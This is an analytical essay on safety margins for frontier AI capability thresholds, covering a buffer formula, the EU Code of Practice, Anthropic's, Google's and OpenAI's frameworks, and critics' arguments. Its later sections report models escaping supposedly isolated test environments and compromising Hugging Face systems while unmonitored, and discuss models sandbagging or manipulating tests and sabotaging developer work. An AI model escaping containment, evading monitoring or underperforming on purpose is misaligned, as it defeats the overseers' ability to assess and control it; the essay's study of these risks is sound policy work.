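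Let *M* be the measured capability and *D* the level at which danger begins. Let *e* be the factor by which better elicitation could raise the measurement, and *g* the factor by which capability could grow before new safeguards are ready. The developer then has to start work on the safeguards as soon as

$$M \ge \frac{D}{e\,g}$$

and the product *eg* is the buffer. Feynman's objection to the O-ring calculation was that it had neither an expected demand nor a known point of failure. An AI developer is only slightly better off, with a lower bound for *M* and an expert judgement for *D*.

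### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code includes an explicit safety margin (Measure 4.1). For each major risk, the developer normally defines tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable, and must leave a margin for later growth in capability, weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that fail.

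A model's capability can grow after an assessment, even without retraining, because people build better tools around it. Developers also have to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached so far, which is the kind of forecast they need for *g*.

The Code's discussion of weaknesses in the assessment mentions poor elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. In principle, a company could calculate *e* from its own record. Suppose that for 19 earlier models, later work raised the original test results by factors between 1.1 and 2.5. If a twentieth model resembles the others, the ranking argument behind conformal prediction gives at least a 95% chance that its factor will not exceed 2.5. But companies often change their training methods, so the new model may not resemble the earlier ones, and few companies have 19 comparable cases.

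The allowance for safeguards covers people who circumvent or switch them off, and models that subvert them. If a developer believes its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and the true figure is 95%, five times as many get through as it expects. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so a buffer expressed in capability cannot represent this error.

A developer that follows the Code may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer has to take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, and it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also describe its margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

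The Code does not specify how large a margin should be. A risk estimate may be a probability, a score or a word such as "moderate", so a company could apparently comply with a written argument and no number. By contrast, the European building codes have partial factors that a committee publishes and every designer uses. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's chapter call it the best framework of its kind in the world, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it far stricter than current industry practice. Both are comparing it with other rules for AI, which have no fixed margins either.

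### How large the buffer would have to be

The formula gives some idea of the size. Suppose the measured capability is the length of task that a company's models can complete, and that it doubles every four months. Testing a model, deciding what to do and putting new safeguards in place takes six months. Capability then grows by a factor of

$$g = 2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$$

before the safeguards are ready. If better elicitation could also double the measured result, the buffer has to be about 5.7. A developer who thinks danger begins with tasks that take an expert 40 hours would have to start work on safeguards when its models can complete 7-hour tasks.

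| Doubling time | Testing plus response | Buffer for growth alone | Buffer if elicitation could double the result | Alarm level if danger begins at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2.8 | 5.7 | 7 hours |
| 3 months | 6 months | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5 hours |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1.7 | 3.4 | 12 hours |
| 4 months | 12 months | 8.0 | 16 | 2.5 hours |

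The buffer depends exponentially on the response time divided by the doubling time, so a modest error in either has a large effect. If capability turns out to double every three months instead of four, a buffer of 5.7 is too small. A company that prepares its safeguards in advance and can install them in three months needs a much smaller buffer. Infrequent testing requires a larger buffer, because a model may pass the alarm level just after a test. If the company tests only every six months, the total delay can then reach twelve months.

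Large buffers can cause false alarms. With a buffer of 16, the alarm goes off when a model can complete tasks of two and a half hours, which many harmless and useful models may be able to do. The company would then restrict models that don't need restricting, and its staff might stop taking the alarm seriously. The formula also assumes steady growth. If a new training method produces a sudden jump in capability, that jump could use up a buffer based on the average rate.

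### Anthropic's compute buffer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a numerical safety margin in advance in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). It measured the margin in effective compute, roughly the amount of computing needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which danger begins.

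In the worst case, a model is just below the alarm level at one test and four times higher at the next, which leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before it becomes dangerous. Training can continue within that margin while the evaluators work. If the training run uses a constant amount of computing per day and took 60 days to reach that point, the evaluators have another 30 days. To allow for elicitation, the policy separately counted a model as dangerous if further training at less than 1% of the original cost could make it so. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model set off the alarm before the required safeguards existed.

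The sixfold buffer lasted about a year. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy updates that the evaluators in one area had not explicitly designed their tests to establish the buffer, and that no available technique could predict it with confidence. Some tests also omitted basic elicitation methods, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought the added risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but noted that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

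From October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required evaluators to match the effort they expected from attackers, estimate informally how further scaling would change the results, and argue that the model was still far enough from each capability threshold. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and it commits Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

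Unlike NASA with its turbine blades, Anthropic openly explained why it dropped the number, and its reasons are plausible. Effective compute was never a measure of danger, and a sixfold increase might add a little or a lot to a particular ability. But an outsider could at least ask whether a test had a sixfold buffer. The terms "sufficiently far" and "strong" leave much more to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

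### Thresholds and precaution in current frameworks

Of the three leading developers, Google DeepMind describes its early warnings in the most detail. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, each the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a foreseeable way. Each level has an alert threshold, meant to warn the company if a model could reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The threshold includes the growth allowance *g*, but the framework does not give it a number. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up and its "safety buffer" becomes too small. It may also move the threshold after an alarm if the model proves to be far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the alarm was too cautious, but repeatedly moving the threshold this way could use up the buffer.

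OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including cyberattacks, and has two levels, High and Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework. One reason was that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore acted without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

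Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but it said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis, so Anthropic took part of the precaution without concluding that the model had crossed it. Its current policy builds some precaution into a threshold by recommending safeguards against sabotage as soon as it is plausible that an AI system could carry it out.

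Precaution is harder to apply when a rule has several conditions. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cyber risk. Safety experts claimed that the framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability. If a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, failure to demonstrate an ability doesn't show that the model lacks it. A precautionary rule would require evidence that the ability is absent.

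All three companies have accepted in some form that tests can miss a model's abilities. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that no one could truly establish an upper bound on what a generative model can do. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, promised to test specially adapted versions of a model to find the worst case "we know of". Google says it is cautious because other people may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that outsiders will try harder than its own staff. In that area, it therefore also uses evidence of how much its models speed up its own work.

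Google treats the risk as acceptable if an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the framework's levels. If elicitation understates the capabilities of a model just over a threshold, the model will therefore go without the safeguards designed for it. The alert threshold protects against this only if it is far enough below the critical level.

A threshold also has to stay fixed long enough for anyone to measure the distance to it. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and says that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial cause. Since July, AI that only keeps overall progress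 from slowing down does not count. The causes of a speed-up are hard to separate, so even afterwards people may disagree about whether a model crossed the threshold.

A warning also protects people only if the company acts on it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build larger models outran its safety measures. It now promises to delay development only when it has a significant lead over its competitors or strong evidence that they all have strong safety measures, though it says it would consider a pause in other cases too. It argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may become less safe. This may be right, but under the new policy the size of the buffer alone no longer determines when development stops.

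### From a test score to harm

A safety factor of 1.5 for a beam compares two loads in the same unit. A buffer of 5.7 in task length has no such connection to harm. If *N* groups a year attempt an attack, *p*<sub>0</sub> is each group's chance of success without the model and *p*<sub>1</sub> its chance with the model, and a successful attack does harm *H*, then

$$\text{extra expected harm per year} = N\,(p_1 - p_0)\,H$$

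At best, a capability test gives some information about *p*<sub>1</sub>. Suppose the model raises an attack's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. On average, it then causes one extra successful attack per century if there are five attempts a year, and one per year if there are 500, although its test score is the same in both cases. The number of attempts depends on who has access to the model and what they want, and *p*<sub>1</sub> also depends on how well the potential victims defend themselves.

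Even *p*<sub>1</sub> may not rise in proportion to the score. If an attack consists of ten independent steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it completes all ten about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes them about 35% of the time, more than three times as often. But if the attack also needs a laboratory skill that the model can't teach, the same improvement may make almost no difference.

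Researchers can measure a model's effective compute, the length of tasks it can complete, the share of problems it solves or how much it helps novices, but there is no accepted way to convert any of these into a probability of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast this with older industries such as nuclear power, where British regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable and one below one in a million broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability as a substitute for such limits. They argue that this makes it hard to justify a particular safeguard or decide how strong it should be, because the threshold is no longer tied to a concrete accident. Relying on capability also leaves out harms that a capability test wouldn't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

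Some researchers are writing out the steps of possible attacks or accidents and estimating a probability for each. This would at least show which estimates matter most. Where people can't agree on the probabilities, robust decision making might help, but Ziosi and colleagues note that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

### Test environments that were not isolated

Every buffer in this section depends on the assumption that the test is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Models at other companies also escaped their test environments. The engineers had wrongly believed that these environments were isolated.

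The engineers' own model of the system was wrong. A developer normally tests a model to find out whether it needs stronger safeguards. If the test itself can do harm, some of those safeguards have to be in place beforehand, so the developer has to choose them before it knows what the model can do. According to Fortune, the models involved in the incident reportedly operated by themselves for days, which also bears on the earlier dispute about independent work. The incident shows how soon a company's models can acquire an ability that its safeguards depend on them lacking. It doesn't prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in that dispute, because that model was not involved.

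OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, and made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing required. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

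In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Making the case at this earlier stage would allow it to cover training and testing as well as release. But it would have to rely on forecasts and results from smaller or unfinished models, so it would need a larger allowance for growth in capability than a case for a finished model. It would also need evidence that the isolation works, since the July incident showed that a developer's confidence in it is not enough.

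### The dispute over unreasonable confidence

The strongest critics think these frameworks imply more knowledge than anyone has. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but write in their own names. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where people have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detection, and allow for the mines they can't yet detect. They found that the frameworks did best at avoiding detectable dangers and had almost nothing on allowing for dangers that can't yet be detected.

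One method Collman and colleagues used was to insert missing words into the companies' sentences. A sentence about models that "pose risks of severe harm" became one about models that "we assess to" pose such risks. The change matters because several frameworks treated measured capabilities as the real ones, so they assumed that a model had not crossed a threshold if no test had detected it. Collman and colleagues also warn that a highly capable model may deliberately do badly on tests. If so, the factor *e* has no known limit, and it may be largest for the most dangerous models. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

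Another complaint is that companies leave out risks they don't understand well. Anthropic's March 2025 policy mentioned highly persuasive AI as a possible danger but made no commitments about it, on the grounds that the capability was not yet understood well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that in a more mature industry, poor understanding would be a reason for a larger safety margin. They want every company to publish a probability of catastrophe that includes unknown causes, even if the number is partly a guess, and to stop when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefit.

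Developers argue that they have to make decisions before such estimates are possible. Anthropic compared its first policy to building an aeroplane while flying it, and defined the safeguards for the next level of danger without waiting to understand all the later ones. It now considers detailed lists of future safeguards too rigid, because both the models and the best tests change quickly. Google likewise says that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing and that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. On this view, a rough threshold with some precaution is better than none, and companies can refine it as they learn.

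Others have also found thresholds practical enough to adopt. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI's decisions in August show that a company can take expensive precautions without first calculating a probability, although it took them after a serious breach and not only because of a warning from its tests.

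Part of the critics' case is now out of date. Anthropic's risk reports discuss the danger that remains after safeguards, which is one of the things Collman and colleagues asked for. The company says these reports quantify risk, and its policy provides for outside experts to review them in some circumstances. But the policy still doesn't specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and neither does Google's framework or the EU Code.

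Critics could check such a number much more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently far", although publishing it would not make it reliable. NASA managers' estimate of the shuttle's failure risk was far too low, but Feynman could show that it was wrong because they had stated it. A published estimate for an AI model would be useful for the same reason, as long as nobody treated it as a measured margin.

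Ziosi and colleagues also object to how companies choose what to compare their models with. Many developers consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, but they use different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model adds 10% to the risk and every developer considers that small, the risk more than doubles after eight models. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out this kind of comparison with competitors, writing that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. Google's framework now lets the company consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available. Anthropic's current policy also allows such arguments, but if one plays a major part in a decision, the company's board and an independent trust must approve the report, which must also discuss the absolute level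 of risk.
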